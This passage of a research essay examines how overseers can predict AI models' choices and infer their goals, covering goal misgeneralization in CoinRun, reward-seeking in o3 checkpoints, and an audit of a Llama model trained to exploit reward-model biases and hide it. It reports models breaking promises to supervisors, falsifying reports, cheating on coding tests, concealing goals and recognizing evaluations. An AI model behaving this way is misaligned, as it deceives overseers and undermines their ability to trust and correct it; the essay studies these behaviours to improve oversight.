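Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Before post-training, probes could perfectly separate true from false statements in Apertus 1.5 8B, but the model's answers tended to rank false statements above true ones (d′ = −0.88). After fine-tuning, the answers also separated them perfectly. The model already encoded whether the statements were true, and training changed whether its answers reflected this. Someone who saw only the answers could mistake the change for the model learning geography or the meaning of "not".

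The two lenses are not cleanly separable. Laubrock swapped internal states between the versions of each model from before and after training to see which states carried the change. From about the middle of the network onward, they were the states at the positions after the statement, where the model forms its answer. In earlier layers, training had also changed how the models encoded the statement itself, most strongly in OLMo 2.

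Laubrock also used a model's internal activity to predict its mistakes. Fine-tuning OLMo 2 on about 2,000 correctly labeled news texts raised its d′ to 2.18 on newspaper articles but lowered it to −0.58 on the chat messages, because the features that distinguish AI-written news indicate the opposite label in chats. Laubrock had also trained a probe on the model's activity, recorded on news texts before fine-tuning. The probe's scores for the chat messages correlated at 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers, compared with 0.04 for models trained on random labels.

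Someone who knew who wrote each message and assumed the model would answer correctly would have predicted these answers badly. The probe did better because it captured the cues the model had learned to use. Classifiers based on the words and letter sequences in the same news texts also predicted the answers, but less well (0.32 and 0.43).

### Stated and measured weights

Todd's clinicians could not say accurately how they weighed the cues, and later studies have often found that people's stated and measured weights differ. Such a difference does not always show a lack of self-knowledge. As *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) points out, people may judge inconsistently or have different attributes in mind from the ones the researcher measured. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes these studies as comparing two attempts to recover a policy,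 one from the judgments and one from the judge's own description, either of which can go wrong.

People do better when they only have to recognize their policy. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, examined a method in which participants look for their own policy, expressed as cue weights, among several others. Dhami and Mumpower report that participants were quite successful, so people may know more about how they judge than they can put into numbers. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies. They recognized the policies they had stated no better than the ones researchers had derived from their decisions.

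Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* that people's accuracy about how they made choices varied considerably but was often high, and higher than a group of decision scientists had predicted. The study's method allowed for strategies other than weighing every attribute.

The cue that a language model names as most important is often not the one that influenced its choice most. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), the named cue was the most influential one in 57% of choices about drugs, 70% of choices about policy and 56% of choices about software. Some mismatches occurred when two cues were nearly tied, but others occurred when one clearly dominated. *What Counts as Evidence?* reports that 13 language models could identify the same piece of evidence and still rely on it to very different degrees.

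A model's rating of a cue's importance can also be hard to compare with the cue's measured weight. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled foreign-worker status highly important in 57% of the credit cases, which Weller and Barkett count as a mismatch with its behavior. But when the prompt gave no guidance, the cue's share of Haiku's measured policy was 0.15, slightly more than its share of the lender's policy. Its share of Haiku's policy fell to 0.03 only when the prompt described the lender's policy.

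A model might also guess its weights correctly, since most people prefer larger apartments. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ruled this out by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 fictional agents with random preferences. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each agent had five random weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training data never included the weights.

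| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights used in new choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and weights used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports by the original model and weights used | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported weights and weights used, after training on correct reports for other agents | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models made each choice and each report in a separate conversation, so they could not infer the weights from their earlier choices. Training on correct reports also raised the correlations for agents that had not appeared in the fine-tuning, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, although common sense could help the models guess these agents' preferences.

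Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models observe their own decisions. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may also have taught a model to describe Macbeth's tastes, and the model could repeat that description without using the process that makes the choices. Singh and colleagues call the finding the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but agree that it does not settle the question.

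*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) follows the same design but separately measures how well a model's choices follow the intended weights and how well its reports follow the weights it uses. The distinction matters because the model learns the intended weights imperfectly. Plunkett and colleagues found that GPT-4o's reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights it used, which correlated at 0.84 with the intended weights. If the reports correlated at 0.64 with the intended weights and reflected none of the model's departures from them, they would still correlate at 0.64 × 0.84, or 0.54, with the weights it used. A model's reports show that it knows its own policy only if they follow those departures, just as an overseer's predictions must follow a target model where it departs from the task.

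### What linear summaries leave out

Most of these studies measure weights by assuming that a judge adds up the cues. In 1964, Hammond and colleagues described clinicians' reasoning as "nearly identical with the multiple-regression procedure". By 1996, Hammond considered this emphasis on regression a "sin of commission" and noted that the lens model does not require it.

But a weighted sum can fit a process that involves no weighing. Suppose two lenders check whether applicants have a steady job and whether they have savings. Half of the applicants have a steady job, half have savings, and the two are unrelated. The strict lender approves only people with both, and the lenient lender approves anyone with at least one.

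Ordinary regression gives the two lenders identical weights, so G is 1. Each lender's decisions correlate at 0.82 with their linear summary, close to the average of 0.80 for human judges in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection. But the lenders disagree about everyone who has a job or savings but not both, which is half of the applicants. The whole difference is in C, which is −1:

r = 1 × 0.82 × 0.82 − 1 × 0.58 × 0.58 = 0.33

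The approval rates of 25% and 75% would show that the lenders differ, but this might look like a difference in generosity. A logistic regression with a different cut-off for each lender would reproduce both sets of decisions perfectly, but it can't show whether the strict lender adds up points or rejects an application at the first missing item.

C helps here because both lenders respond to the combination of job and savings. When only the target model has such an interaction, C stays near zero and the model's R falls, so the model looks inconsistent.

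An interaction can also make a cue appear to have no effect. If a model rewards long stays at one address for older applicants and penalizes them equally for younger ones, the cue's average weight may be zero even though it determines the outcome in many cases. Researchers can add interactions to the regression, but the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of cues. The 45 cues in the court study form 990 pairs, nearly one for each of the 1,000 decisions.

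Other researchers have described human judgment with simple rules instead of weighted sums. Dhami and Mumpower cite Gerd Gigerenzer's "fast and frugal" heuristics, some of which base a decision on a single cue, and note that Dhami and Ayton successfully captured judgment policies with such rules. An overseer who only needs to predict ordinary cases may do equally well with either description. The choice matters more for unusual cases, such as an applicant who fails on the most important cue but excels on all the others, and for anyone who wants to infer a model's goals from its cue weights.

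The results also depend on which cues the researcher lists and how they are coded. In the court study, GPT-5.4-mini coded the 45 cues and was also one of the ten models tested. Laubrock's 34 text properties predicted authorship less well than simple word counts did, so they must have left out some useful information. If a model reacts to an unlisted cue, the regression may attribute that cue's effect to a listed one that tends to occur with it. Weller and Barkett call their fitted weights the "behavioral ground truth", but they acknowledge that a different set of cues could change the measured policy.

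## From predicting choices to knowing goals

An overseer who can predict a model's choices may go on to infer what the model is trying to achieve. A goal, in this sense, is an outcome that the model keeps steering toward when its circumstances change. "We predict the model well, so we know what it is after" sounds like a single step, but it relies on four assumptions besides the good record:

1. The predictions succeed because the overseer has the goal right, and not merely because they know the task.
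2. No other plausible goal would have led to the same choices in the cases observed.
3. The model is competent enough for its choices to reveal what it is pursuing.
4. The same goal will guide its choices in new cases, including those where nobody is checking.

Baseline predictors and the model-specific part of the match help account for knowledge of the task. The other assumptions can fail even for an overseer who has studied the model closely and never made a wrong prediction.

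### The coin at the end of the level

In the best-known example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall.

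The trained agent reached the coin reliably. Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random positions in new levels. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but pursued something other than what training had rewarded.

Suppose one overseer had predicted throughout training that the agent would go to the coin, and another that it would run to the right. Both would have been right every time. Each observation changes the odds between their two hypotheses as follows:

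new odds = old odds × P(observation | seeks coin) / P(observation | runs right)

On a training level, the agent's behavior is equally probable under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and observing the agent on even 10,000 training levels leaves the odds unchanged.

On these levels, the coin's position and the rightward direction are perfectly correlated cues. The task depends on the coin's position and the agent depends on the rightward direction, so their agreement is false in the same way as that of two people who estimate house prices from different but correlated cues. The match between the task and the agent, G, is 1, so the agent's departure from the task is zero. The model-specific part of the match is therefore zero for every overseer, even one who knows exactly what the agent has learned.

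Moving the coin breaks the correlation, but the results still need a baseline, because an agent that ignores coins will touch some by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent got 59.13% of the randomly placed coins and a baseline agent got 55.50%. The standard agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it was pursuing coins. According to the paper, the small difference plausibly came from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

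Suppose that when the coin is out of its usual place, an agent that wants it gets it in 95% of levels, and an agent that ignores it gets it in 55.5%. Getting the coin in such a level is then only 1.7 times as likely for an agent that wants it (0.95/0.555), while missing it is 8.9 times as likely for an agent that ignores it (0.445/0.05). If an overseer tests a coin-ignoring agent on 100 levels, and the coin has a 2% chance of being out of place in each, there is a 41% chance that the overseer never sees the agent miss it.

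A little variety in training can prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in a maze kept heading for the cheese's usual corner until the cheese's position in training varied over quite a large area. So an overseer who knows the training was varied still has to test what the agent learned.

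### Ruling out one rival goal leaves others

Moving the coin shows that the agent was not seeking it, but the goals "run right" and "go to the end wall" still predict the same behavior. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these goals by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time.

The system was trained with an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic had learned something different from the actor. It gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference. An overseer who inferred the system's goal from the critic's estimates would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stay at the wall.

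Sometimes the training rewards do not even favor the intended goal over its rival. In another maze, the reward was always a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. "Find yellow things" and "find diagonal lines" both fit the training perfectly, so only the researchers' intentions could make one of them the right goal.

An agent can also come to treat a means as a goal. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which required a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. In the original mazes, collecting keys would have looked to an overseer like a sensible way to open chests.

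### Why behavior cannot reveal both preferences and competence

The CoinRun agent may have wanted coins but been unable to recognize them in unfamiliar places. Langosco and colleagues' interpretation assumes that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone cannot justify such an assumption.

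They describe an agent by a reward function R, which specifies what it values, and a planner p, which turns those values into a policy π, the action it takes in every situation:

p(R) = π

The observer in their proof already knows π and can therefore predict every action perfectly. But any reward function at all is compatible with π, because there is always a planner that ignores its reward function and produces π anyway. For an agent that always runs right, three of the possible descriptions are:

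| What the agent values | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Each step to the right | Takes the action it values most |
| Each step in any other direction | Takes the action it values least |
| Nothing | Runs right whatever it values |

If an agent always acts optimally, observing it in enough different environments can determine what it values, apart from changes of scale that don't affect its choices. If we don't know how rational the agent is, more observations don't help, because different combinations of values and rationality predict the same action every time.

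The last two descriptions seem contrived, and scientists usually prefer simple explanations to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measured a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any description determines the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The three in the table add almost nothing to the policy, so they are about as simple as possible.

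A realistic description of a person is probably longer, because it has to include facts about particular biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Reversing both the values and the planner gives a description of about the same length, so we can't tell what someone wants from its exact opposite by choosing the simplest description. These results assume that the descriptions are written in a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic descriptions are longer.

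People infer one another's goals every day, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could have learned them from observation alone.

A common assumption is that an agent chooses better options more often than worse ones. The logistic regression that recovers a model's weights from its choices of apartments relies on this assumption. In the regression, a model that chooses apartment A over apartment B 73% of the time has a score s of about 1. Suppose s = βd, where d is how much more the agent values A than B, and β is how reliably it chooses what it values. A score of 1 then fits both an agent that prefers A (d = 1, β = 1) and one that prefers B but tends to choose what it likes less (d = −1, β =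 −1). If we assume β is positive, d must be positive too, so the agent prefers A.

This assumption allows for random mistakes but not for systematic ones. A model that always drops the remainder in long division would seem to prefer wrong answers. An overseer can look for such cases by explicitly asking the model to do the right thing. If it succeeds, inability is a less likely explanation for its usual behavior. If it fails, it may lack the ability or be hiding it.

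Langosco and colleagues made their own assumptions explicit in a formal definition of goal misgeneralization, which compares how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were not. In a simple grid, the calculation gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to an agent that always found its target and to one that went to the target's old location. It gave a probability of 0.07 to an agent that had memorized a single route. Identifying the particular goal requires a further assumption about which goals are likely beforehand. They acknowledge that this assumption is generally hard to specify and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

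### Teaching a model that its grader wants something else

Training a language model can create an ambiguity like that of the coin and the wall. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's answers. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both goals lead to the same answers.

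To separate them, researchers could simply state in a prompt that the grader wants something unusual. But a capable model may suspect a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one such experiment and wrote its code the way users were said to prefer. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, instead changed what models believed before testing them:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about an imaginary world. In this world, the grader rewards one coding style and another authority prefers the opposite style.
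2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

The documents described what each authority wanted, but never showed a model obeying, so a model could not just imitate an example. A blog version of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the measure as

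grader gap = rate of the style when the grader wants it − rate when the other authority wants it

Preliminary experiments included only one authority's preference, and they failed. For example, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was told that European Union law favored a certain style, it inferred that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style. Putting two authorities in conflict prevents this inference.

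Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, all taken before any safety training. In 14 coding evaluations, they set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against one another in pairs to see which the model favored. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three, while preferences among those three changed comparatively little.

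The grader gap measures relative influence, so it would also grow if a model merely cared less about the other authority. That explanation is unlikely, because it would require users, leadership and EU law to have lost about the same amount of influence, and Højmark and colleagues included EU law as an authority that should matter little to begin with.

One task tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its work only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

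| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest, but they made it much more honest when they led it to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. An overseer who saw only that version would have correctly predicted that it would keep its promise 91% of the time, and might have concluded that it valued honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small difference at the early stage and a large one at the late stage.

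### How far the grader results can be trusted

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users sided slightly more with the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favored the grader.

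Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests provided a more independent check, because another organization, Redwood Research, had trained them. For one style, the average grader gap was 86 percentage points for a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. Redwood had also judged that the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had absorbed its training more thoroughly than that of Kimi K2.5.

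The rising trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The fine-tuning may have changed the models in other ways, and the models did not always recall the documents while working. A gap of zero could therefore mean that a model doesn't care what the grader wants, or that the documents had too little effect. More capable models might also notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

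Even a large gap doesn't establish the model's final goal. A model may want the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid modification and pursue something else later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself. As with the coin and the wall, a test that distinguishes between two goals may not distinguish either of them from a third.

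### An audit of a model with a planted goal

Researchers usually can't check whether a claim about a model's goal is true, but they can train a model to have a particular goal and see whether others can find it. In 2025, Anthropic had four teams investigate a model it had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score responses during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues described this audit and built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

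Researchers first trained Llama on documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for responses that recommend movies or add chocolate to recipes. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of these biases, and the resulting model exploited the other five as well.

An overseer with a complete list of the rewarded habits could predict the movie recommendations perfectly but would have no reason to expect those five biases. One who knew that the model's goal was to please reward models, and knew what it believed about them, could predict all of these behaviors. The advantage of knowing the goal depended on the training method. A version that had only learned to imitate high-scoring responses did not extend its behavior to the five biases, so a list of habits would have described it better than a goal.

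After training to resist questioning, the model almost never revealed its goal when asked, even by an automated questioner that already had the answer. In one conversation, it falsely denied having any "hidden agendas" just after mentioning that July has 31.0 days. The unnecessary decimal place is one of the biases it had learned to exploit.

Two other methods had sometimes worked on Anthropic's original model. Having it write the user's side of a conversation revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of attempts, and having it complete a third-person description of the assistant did so in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed on the replication. An auditor who relied on them could have cleared the replication, which had the same goal but revealed it less often.

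Looking inside the model was more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature, or pattern of internal activity, that appeared both when the model exploited many of the biases and when it processed the original documents about them. This suggests that the model had connected the separate habits. But in the original Llama model, the feature mostly responded to technical and scientific text. The researchers also already knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have led an auditor to the goal.

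Researchers can score an audit when they have planted the goal themselves, but a planted goal may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Auditors should also examine models with no planted goal, because otherwise an auditor who reports a hidden goal in every model would appear to have a perfect record.

### Low risk because of limited ability

Developers already make claims about the goals of models in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this argument for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were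 limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's review was relatively brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but METR says no conclusions were changed.

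Anthropic's report combines several kinds of evidence. The table paraphrases some of its claims. In these claims, "misalignment" means severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic might not know about.

| Claim | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities | What the models can do |
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that misalignment is unlikely | Knowledge of other models |
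| Experience with deliberately adversarial training suggests that it is somewhat unlikely | Knowledge of training in general |
| These models' own training is somewhat unlikely to have produced it | Knowledge of how Anthropic trained them |
| An alignment assessment makes it unlikely | Observation of the models themselves |
| Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from it | Knowledge of the safeguards |

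Only the alignment assessment is mainly about how these particular models behave. Experience with earlier models resembles what Cronbach called stereotype accuracy. It can be a good guide, but it would support the same conclusion about a new model even if that model behaved differently from them.

Anthropic concludes from these claims that such misalignment is very unlikely. This conclusion is stronger than any of the supporting claims about misalignment, which can be reasonable if the evidence is independent. Suppose the initial probability of misalignment is 20%, and three pieces of evidence each divide the odds by three. The probability falls to about 1% if they are independent, but only to about 8% if all three repeat the same information. A model that recognizes tests could look safe in several assessments for the same reason. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that its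 models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited doesn't require knowing its goals. If the model can't carry out a catastrophically harmful plan, it won't cause catastrophic harm, whatever its goals are. For the same reason, its harmless record is weak evidence about what it would do with greater abilities. But the argument assumes that the model isn't hiding what it can do, and whether it is depends partly on its goals.

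METR's next review, the November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), suggests that such arguments may not hold for long. METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. As models become more capable, developers will have to rely more on safeguards or on knowledge of the models' goals.

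### When reliable prediction is enough

An overseer might reply that goals don't matter as long as the predictions are right. A lender, for example, may only need to know which applicants a model will reject. If every level the CoinRun agent plays has the coin at the right-hand end, wrongly believing that its goal is the coin does no harm. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof supports this reply, because the descriptions it shows to be indistinguishable all predict exactly the same actions.

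The reply works when new cases resemble the old ones and the overseer can tolerate some mistakes. After n independent cases without a wrong prediction, the overseer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. With 3,000 cases, that is 0.1%. If the model then handles a million similar cases, up to about 1,000 predictions could still be wrong. A lender can usually reverse a bad decision, but even one wrong prediction may be unacceptable when a model controls a power grid.

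That calculation gives no prediction for a new kind of case. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, but a real overseer has seen only some of them and must guess what will carry over to the rest. Knowing a model's goal is useful because it lets the overseer predict behavior in situations that nobody has observed. For example, an overseer who knew that the late o3 model followed the grader could predict that it would become less honest if it believed that the grader had stopped rewarding honesty, even though its record of kept promises would suggest otherwise.

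Knowing a model's goals also helps predict how its behavior will change as it improves. An agent that wants coins but can't recognize them in new places may behave exactly like one that only runs right. If both become better at recognizing objects, only the first will start collecting coins. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, descriptions that give the same policy with the old planner can give different policies with a better one. An overseer relying on the old model's record would not know which behavior to expect.

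### A test for claims to know a model's goal

A claim to know a model's goal is worth more if it leads to correct predictions that other explanations would get wrong. A test could work as follows:

1. The overseer states the goal they attribute to the model. They and their critics list the most plausible rivals.
2. Someone else designs cases in which these goals recommend different actions, mixes in cases where they agree, and checks that the model is able to take each action.
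3. The overseer records the probability of each action before anyone runs the model.
4. Two baseline predictors do the same. One knows only the task, and the other also knows how the developer says the model should behave. Neither has any information about the model's actual behavior.
5. Researchers run the model several times on each case and report the scores separately for cases where the goals conflict and cases where they agree.

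Recording the predictions in advance prevents the overseer from explaining away a wrong claim. Someone who believes an agent wants the coin, and then sees the agent run past it, can always say the agent didn't notice it. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof means that some explanation of this kind exists for any goal and any behavior.

Højmark and colleagues' results on broken promises can illustrate the scoring. Suppose half of the cases come from each version of the model in the earlier table, and each predictor follows one simple rule:

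| Prediction | Correct for the early stage | Correct for the late stage |
|---|---|---|
| It always finishes the task | 32% | 48% |
| It always keeps its promise | 68% | 52% |
| It does what it believes leadership wants | 42% | 11% |
| It does what it believes the grader rewards | 58% | 89% |

The first rule represents someone who knows only the task, and the second represents someone who knows that the developer wants honest models. For the late stage, predicting that the model will follow the grader works far better than either rule. For the early stage, it works worse than expecting the model to be honest, even though the model was already somewhat more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. So a factor can measurably influence a model's choices without being the best basis for predicting them. These scores were calculated from results that were already known, so they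 illustrate the method but do not test whether anyone could have predicted the results.

The test needs few cases if they are well chosen. If two goals lead to different actions in each of 20 unrelated cases, an overseer who guesses has about a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right.

Some of the cases should involve behavior unlike anything the overseer has already seen, as with the five biases left out of Llama's training. Otherwise, the overseer could succeed using only a list of the model's habits. The cases should also be hard for the model to recognize as a test, which may be the most difficult requirement to meet. If the model recognizes the test, the overseer may learn only how it behaves when it knows it is being tested.

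The baselines also help interpret a failure. An overseer who does better than the task baseline, but no better than someone who has read the developer's description, may know only what the developer wanted. If the overseer does worse than both, their beliefs about the model's goal are hurting their predictions.
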